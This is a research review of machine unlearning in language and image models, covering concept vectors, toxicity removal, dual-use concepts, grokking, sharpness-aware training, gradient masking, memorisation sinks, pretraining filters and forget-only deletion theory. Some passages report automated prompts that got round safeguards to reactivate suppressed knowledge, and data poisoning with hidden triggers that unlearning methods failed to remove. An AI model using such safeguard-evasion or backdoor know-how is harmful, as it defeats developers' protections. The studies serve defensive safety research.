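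Toxic language may therefore involve more of the network than a method that targets one layer can reach. But the results don't show that toxicity is harder to remove than knowledge. On Llama, the knowledge method scored zero on a combined measure of removal and general ability, which implies that the model's general accuracy had fallen to chance. On the same model, the toxicity method improved the combined score from 0.34 to 0.43. The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and toxicity with a classifier that judged the model's writing, so the percentage reductions are not directly comparable.

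Toxicity is also a tendency rather than a skill, so a model can become less likely to write insults while still being able to. Atil and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the weights that promote toxic words, while leaving those weights largely unchanged.

### Can a concept have a location?

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found many small parts of networks that matter a lot to a particular concept. We would not expect this if concepts were hard to remove because their traces are spread throughout a network. Each unit in an MLP layer has a list of weights, called a vector, that determines how the unit affects the rest of the network. The researchers calculated which tokens each vector makes more likely. One vector promoted "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm"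 and "wand", among others.

Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have 352,256 such vectors. The researchers filtered them automatically, had GPT-4 score how clearly each remaining vector expressed a concept, and checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They then added random noise to one vector at a time, and kept a vector only if the noise changed the model's answers about its concept and left answers about other concepts mostly unchanged. This gave 285 concept vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

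Hong and colleagues then applied a range of unlearning methods to these concepts. They measured how far the model's answers still overlapped with its original ones, where 1 means no change, and how many of each vector's 200 top tokens stayed the same. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Method | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts | Overlap in the vector's top tokens |
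|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| MEMIT (fact editing) | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Damaging the concept vector alone | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Gradient difference and NPO changed the model's answers drastically but left the concept vectors almost intact. The vectors hardly changed even when the researchers trained only the MLP layers that contain them. Damaging only the concept vector, which is less than 0.001% of the model's weights, roughly halved the overlap for that concept and barely affected the overlap for other concepts. The remaining overlap suggests that other weights also hold information about the concept.

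An intact vector may no longer influence the model, so Hong and colleagues also tested prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For ten concepts in Llama, gradient difference had reduced the vector's average activation from 2.50 to 2.14, but prompts found by an automated search raised it to 3.51. The prompts could still make the model use the vector, which is good evidence that gradient difference had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

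These results weaken the claim that concepts are hard to remove because they have no location, but only for the concepts tested. The researchers chose concepts for their clear and influential vectors, and didn't test individual facts for comparison. The discussion under Roger's post also includes a warning about using the vectors as a test of removal. A method that aims to change the vectors will score well on that test whatever else remains in the weights, and a test based on retraining is harder to game.

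### One concept with two uses

Often a developer wants to remove only part of a concept. Knowledge of computer security helps people both to protect systems and to attack them. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts about 68 concepts of this kind, including security, disinformation and encryption. They trained models on both halves, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Another language model scored how harmful the answers to harmful questions were, and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were. "Separation" is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

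| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half and on refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

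The last row serves as a retrained reference for this stage of training. It shows that a model can learn the harmless uses without the harmful ones, so the two can be separated in principle. The best unlearning method achieved only half as much separation. Gradient difference made the model almost as harmless as the reference but much less helpful.

Entanglement between the two uses is a likely cause, but the experiment didn't compare the pairs with unrelated texts. Kale and Harris also used the same settings for all models without tuning them, and better settings might narrow the gap. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so methods could have separated the two partly by style, which would make the task easier than it should be.

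Some concepts were harder to separate than others, but which ones were harder varied between models. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, but among the three worst for all four methods in Llama. How hard a concept is to separate therefore seems to depend on how a particular model represents it.

### Abilities that came from the data

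Removing a dataset can mean removing a skill, even if the request doesn't mention one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from a dataset and can use beyond it. In their example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by a competitor's model, and later has to remove them. The model may then be unable to reproduce any of the solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them.

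To match a model that never trained on the solutions, the model must also lose that improvement. Suppose the model solves 60% of new problems and a reference model retrained without the solutions solves 45%. After successful removal, the model should solve about 45%. If it still solves 60%, the solutions are still influencing it. If it solves 10%, the method has removed mathematical ability that came from other data. If the other data would have taught the model just as much, the reference will also solve 60%, and the model should keep the whole ability.

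Poisoned data raise the same issue. An attacker might add examples that make a model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. Removal then aims to eliminate that behaviour, whether or not the model can recite the examples. Yoon, Jun and No cite tests in which existing methods often failed to eliminate it.

The argument affects how researchers should measure damage. Many evaluations count any loss of general ability as damage, but removal may require part of that loss. Without a reference, researchers can't tell which part is necessary. A developer who only wants a model to stop giving certain answers has no reason to accept such a loss. Yoon, Jun and No agree that stopping those answers can be a reasonable goal, but they wouldn't call it unlearning.

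### Three senses of "harder"

If "harder" means that removal takes a larger change to the model, the kind of content is a poor predictor of how hard it is to remove. Common-sense relations resisted methods that worked better on specific facts, and removing toxic language required changes at several layers. But Baluta and colleagues found that random strings took more steps to remove than ordinary sentences, and Hong and colleagues removed much of a concept by damaging one vector.

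Concepts and skills are probably harder to remove without damage when they share representations with something worth keeping. The gap between the unlearning methods and the reference in *ConceptGuard* suggests this, as does the curvature edit, which stopped most recitation but left logical reasoning almost intact. However, that edit also damaged arithmetic, so a skill that few texts rely on may be no more closely tied to the rest of the model than a rare fact is. Popular facts can also be hard to remove without damage, at least in some models.

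Facts and skills both return easily after removal by common methods. The pretrained facts that Deeb and Roger tested came back, and so did multiplication in Lee and colleagues' models. The reason may lie more in the methods than in the content. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests that common methods add a mechanism that inhibits all the removed content at once. Retraining on a few items would then disable the mechanism and bring back the rest. If so, relearning tests of these methods mainly measure how easily the mechanism fails, and provide little evidence about how the model stores facts or skills.

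After complete removal, a model could regain an arbitrary fact only if someone supplied it, whereas it might work out a skill again from what it still knew. In this respect, skills are harder to remove permanently. But a reference model retrained without the removed content could also work out the skill, so the skill's return would not always mean that the removal had failed.

### A fair comparison

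Nobody appears to have run an experiment that separates the effect of the kind of content from the effects of its frequency, its entanglement and the amount of training data. Such an experiment could adapt the random-label experiments. Researchers would invent an operation on pairs of 100 made-up symbols, giving a table of 10,000 answers. One language model would train on the true table, where the answers follow a rule. Another would train on the same table with the answers shuffled, so that it could only memorise them. Both tables would appear equally often, in the same format and at the same points in otherwise identical training text.

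The researchers would then apply the same unlearning methods to both models and compare them with a reference model that had never seen either table. They could vary the number of copies, and vary entanglement by using the symbols in other text that the model should keep. For each model, they would record how much training the removal took and how much other content it damaged. Finally, they would give the model with the shuffled table a relearning test, and compare how fast the other model and the reference model learned the rule.

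Even with this design, the rule would take far fewer bits to store than the shuffled table's 10,000 arbitrary answers, each of which needs up to 6.6 bits. Testing tables of several sizes would help show whether any difference in how hard they are to remove came from having a rule or from having less to store.

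## Can training make content easier to remove later?

Most removal experiments start with a model that has already been trained. But developers choose how long to train a model, how to word its data and which weights each training example can change. Any of these choices might make later removal easier.

### Before and after grokking

If a network that generalises late separates general rules from individual examples more cleanly, single examples should be easier to remove from it. Liang and Li (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*. They saved each network once at its best early test accuracy, and again after test accuracy rose a second time much later in training, typically around step 500,000. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove between 15% and 50% of the images in two of the ten classes.

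The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, when 15% of the data is removed. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights that matter most for the forget set. SCRUB trains the network to keep its original outputs on the retain set and change them on the forget set.

| Method | Forget set, early | Forget set, grokked | Retain set, early | Retain set, grokked | New images, early | New images, grokked |
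|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 86.3% | 100% | 79.3% | 100% | 73.7% | 80.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 75.6% | 70.9% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Fisher forgetting | 83.6% | 80.4% | 77.1% | 99.4% | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| SCRUB | 85.4% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 89.7% | 73.1% | 81.9% |

The grokked network ended up less accurate on the forget set and more accurate on everything else. Liang and Li attribute this to less overlap between gradients. In the early network, the gradients for the forget set and the retain set had a cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means identical directions), so any step that raised the loss on one set would also raise it on the other. After grokking, the similarity was 0.426.

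I don't think these numbers support the title. Before any removal, the grokked network was 21 percentage points more accurate on the retain set than the early one. SCRUB then lowered the grokked network's retain accuracy by 10 points and the early network's by less than one. The early network also had not fitted its training data, so it was not an example of a network that has memorised but not yet generalised. The gap between training and test accuracy, which equals the average memorisation score, was about 6 points in the early network and 19 in the grokked one. The grokked network had memorised more, so its accuracy on the forget set had further to fall. Its gradients may also have overlapped less simply because it had fitted its training data.

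A plot of the results of gradient ascent at many points in training is better evidence. Accuracy on the forget set stayed close to accuracy on the retain set until the network grokked, then dropped well below it.

Lower accuracy on the forget set is not clearly better either. Most images of the two classes stayed in the retain set, so a retrained reference would still recognise many of the removed ones. In a further experiment with photos of house numbers, a retrained reference classified 84% of the forget set correctly. Gradient ascent left the early network with 11.8% accuracy on that set and the grokked one with 6.4%. The grokked network's result is counted as better, although it is further from the reference. Gradient ascent also cut the grokked network's accuracy on new photos from 93% to 48%. The Fisher result in the table looks much more like successful untraining, because the grokked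 network became about as accurate on the forget set as on new images.

Liang and Li also trained a language model, Phi-1.5, on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, but it never grokked, meaning it showed no delayed generalisation. They instead compared items whose training loss had settled by the 20th of 100 passes with items still improving then. After gradient ascent, a measure of how easily the text could be extracted fell from 0.60 to 0.34 for the items that settled early and to 0.52 for the others. The model therefore lost early-learned items more readily, but this result doesn't test whether delayed generalisation makes content easier to remove.

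Grokking also took five to six times as much training. Liang and Li present it mainly as a way to study which internal representations make content easier to remove.

### Flat minima

One such property might be flatness, meaning low curvature around the point where training ended. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions directly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

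$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}.$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one, which is far less computation than grokking needs. On the house-number photos, gradient ascent left a SAM-trained network 41 to 47% accurate on retained and new photos, compared with 25 to 29% for the early network and 48% for the grokked one. But the SAM-trained network did worse than the early one with a method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

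Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, separated the effects of using SAM in the original training and during removal. They built forget sets with low, medium and high memorisation scores, and used a combined score similar to that of Zhao and colleagues. Using SAM in the original training had mixed effects. On CIFAR-100, removal by gradient difference scored 82 out of 100 after ordinary training, and 73, 80 and 85 after training with three versions of SAM. On ImageNet, the choice of original training made almost no difference.

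Using SAM during removal helped more consistently. One version raised the average score in all 32 combinations of dataset, unlearning method and original training, by 0.1 to 27 points. However, the score rises when a model is less accurate on the forget set than the retrained reference, so some of the improvement could be excessive forgetting.

SAM mostly helped by protecting other content, and ordinary gradient descent often lowered accuracy on the forget set more than SAM did. Tang and Khanna therefore applied SAM to most of the weights but looked for a sharp minimum in the few that mattered most to the forget set. On ImageNet's most memorised images, this raised the score from 79 to 87. The result fits the idea that each memorised item has its own sharp direction, which a method can change without disturbing much else.

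### How the training text words a fact

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three language models on facts about invented people and authors, varying only whether each fact appeared as one sentence or as three paraphrases. They then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or with a method that subtracts the weight changes produced by extra training on those facts.

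The main measure compares how fast the removed and retained facts fade as removal gets stronger. A score of 0.5 means both fade equally fast, so the removal is not selective, and higher scores mean more selective removal. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, paraphrasing raised one score from 0.60 to 0.70. Across all settings and two versions of the measure, the paraphrased facts did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. The four exceptions all came from the version that adjusts for how well each model initially knew the facts.

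This seems to conflict with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that facts shown more often, in varied wording, are harder to remove, but the two studies measured different things. A well-learned fact may take more steps to remove, even if each step weakens it more than it weakens neighbouring facts. Wu and colleagues also didn't run a relearning test, so the paraphrased facts may have been easier to suppress but not easier to remove.

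Putting several facts into one text had the opposite effect. When each training text was a short biography and the forget set contained only some of its facts, most scores were close to 0.5. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the forget set instead contained everything about 12 people, so that it covered whole biographies. Rewriting each biography in one-fact sentences raised scores by 0.09 to 0.14, even though the facts still shared a text. The scores therefore depend on how closely the wording interweaves the facts, as well as on whether the facts appear together.

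A developer could use this by giving each sensitive fact its own sentence. But the developer would have to guess what people will later want removed, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to anticipate. They tested only fine-tuning, where the text is far easier to rewrite than in pretraining.

### Confining content to chosen weights

Another approach is to decide in advance where in the network content will be stored. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method that blocks parts of the gradient so that certain data can change only certain weights. Deleting those weights later should remove what the network learned from that data.

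Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the content they may want to remove, then treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject runs through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
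- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

In one test, researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer, then set the reserved weights to zero at the end to remove the biology content.

For comparison, they trained models on data without biology articles (the weak filter) or without medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well (the strict filter). At any given loss on general text, masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. They then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology:

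| How biology was removed | Retraining steps to reach the unfiltered model's biology loss |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

With masking, the model needed 5 or 6% more computing to learn general content equally well. But masking tolerates labelling mistakes, because once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a bilingual model after leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

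That proportion fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest model they tested is tiny by current standards. They also judged removal only by loss, so the results don't show what the models could still do with biology.

The developer also keeps the complete model from before deletion, and could offer it to trusted users such as medical researchers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to already trained models made of many expert sub-networks. Further training puts hazardous knowledge into removable experts, while the original experts train on general text without the removable ones and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they held.

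### Memorisation sinks

Gradient masking needs a subject that someone can label. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted to isolate word-for-word memorisation of repeated text, whatever its subject. When they trained only reserved units on repeated stories, the model became worse at predicting new stories, because its other units no longer learned from the repeated ones. Deleting the reserved units made it worse still, because the other units had trained alongside them and come to rely on them. Shilov and colleagues' second rule, running safe text without the reserved weights, guards against this dependence.

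With memorisation sinks, the shared units learn from every text. In the main experiment, 70% of each MLP layer's units were shared and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each text had an identifying number that switched on the same subset of sinks whenever the text appeared. Between repetitions of a text, training on other texts partly erases what the shared units have memorised of it, but its sinks are switched off during most of this training. Memorisation therefore builds up in the sinks, while patterns common to many texts build up in the shared units.

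After training, Ghosal and colleagues deleted all the sinks. In a small model trained on 100 stories repeated 128 times each, the loss on those stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deletion closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Predictions on new stories stayed about as good as after ordinary training. In the 360-million-weight model, they were better than after training in which each story appeared only once.

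Much memorised text therefore remains. The method also depends on recognising repeated text. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong number, but isolated much less of the memorised text at 50%. Near-copies could be a serious problem, because models learn passages from them and an exact search would give each near-copy a different number. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether a determined user could still extract the stories.

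### Filtering before training

The most direct option is never to train on the content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter first searched every document for blocklisted terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few to need further checks. The simplest version discarded the rest, while another passed some of them to a small language model trained to recognise hazardous text.

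That second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

However, Shilov and colleagues point out that more than half of what the filter's classifier flags is harmless, and a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested, including those that combined filtering with later suppression, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents.

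Filtering is cheap only for a model that doesn't exist yet. Once training is over, it means paying for the whole run again.

### Distilling into a partly reset network

For a finished model, the damage-and-repair version of distillation that Lee and colleagues proposed offers similar durability at a lower cost than filtering and retraining. The damage step is

$$w_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

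where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how far to reset the network and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times the noise. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, nothing of the old network is left.

The strongest version still takes most of the compute that retraining would. It saves far more on labelling, because it needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

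The result also depends on how well the first step, suppression, works. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Training the model towards equal probabilities for all outputs left it with 80% and 1.3%, and the removal lasted better after distillation. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could add the suppression step with little extra computation.

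### When only the forget set is available

A developer may no longer have the training data, or may not be allowed to keep it. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that exact untraining is sometimes impossible without that data, because the model does not retain information required for the deletion.

Their simplest example is a learner that takes labelled points on a line and stores only the position of the leftmost positive point, as a threshold. A dataset with positive points at 3, 7 and 20 gives a threshold of 3, and so does one with positive points at 3, 15 and 20. Retraining without the point at 3 would give a threshold of 7 for the first dataset and 15 for the second. An unlearning method that receives only the old threshold and the deleted point has the same input in both cases, so it can't give the right answer in both.

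Randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that $K$ datasets produce the same model, but that after the same deletion their retrained references fall in $K$ separate regions, each with probability at least $1-u$. Under the formal standard for untraining with $\delta=0$, the method must land in each region with probability at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-u)$. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

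$$K e^{-\varepsilon}(1-u)\le 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\ln K+\ln(1-u).$$

With 100 such datasets and $u=0.01$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at least 99, so the standard would have to allow the two probabilities to differ by a factor of 99, which makes it almost useless. Radić and colleagues prove a more general version and show that common learners, such as the median and a standard linear classifier, have the same problem.

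A learner can avoid it by memorising more. For $n$ points drawn in a particular way from $N$ possible positions, the ordinary threshold carries $\log_2(N/n)$ bits about the dataset. To allow exact deletion of any $m$ points, up to half the dataset, the model must carry at least

$$m\log_2\frac{N}{n}\ \text{bits}.$$

With 1,000 points and 1,024,000 positions, the threshold carries 10 bits, but deleting up to 100 points requires at least 1,000 bits. In a ridge regression example, the ordinary weights are always zero, so they carry no information about the dataset. Exactly deleting any one of the 800 training examples would still require the model to hold at least 158 bits.

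So memorisation can make exact deletion possible, but the extra information the model stores is a privacy risk. A developer who keeps the training data avoids this problem, because the unlearning method can look up there what the model has discarded.

The theorem does not show that deletion without the retained data must fail in large neural networks, which already memorise far more than a threshold does. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use that memorised information. But the same ambiguity can arise in these networks. If a company has to untrain a document, it can't tell from the document alone whether others state the same fact, and gradient ascent on that document makes the answer less likely either way.
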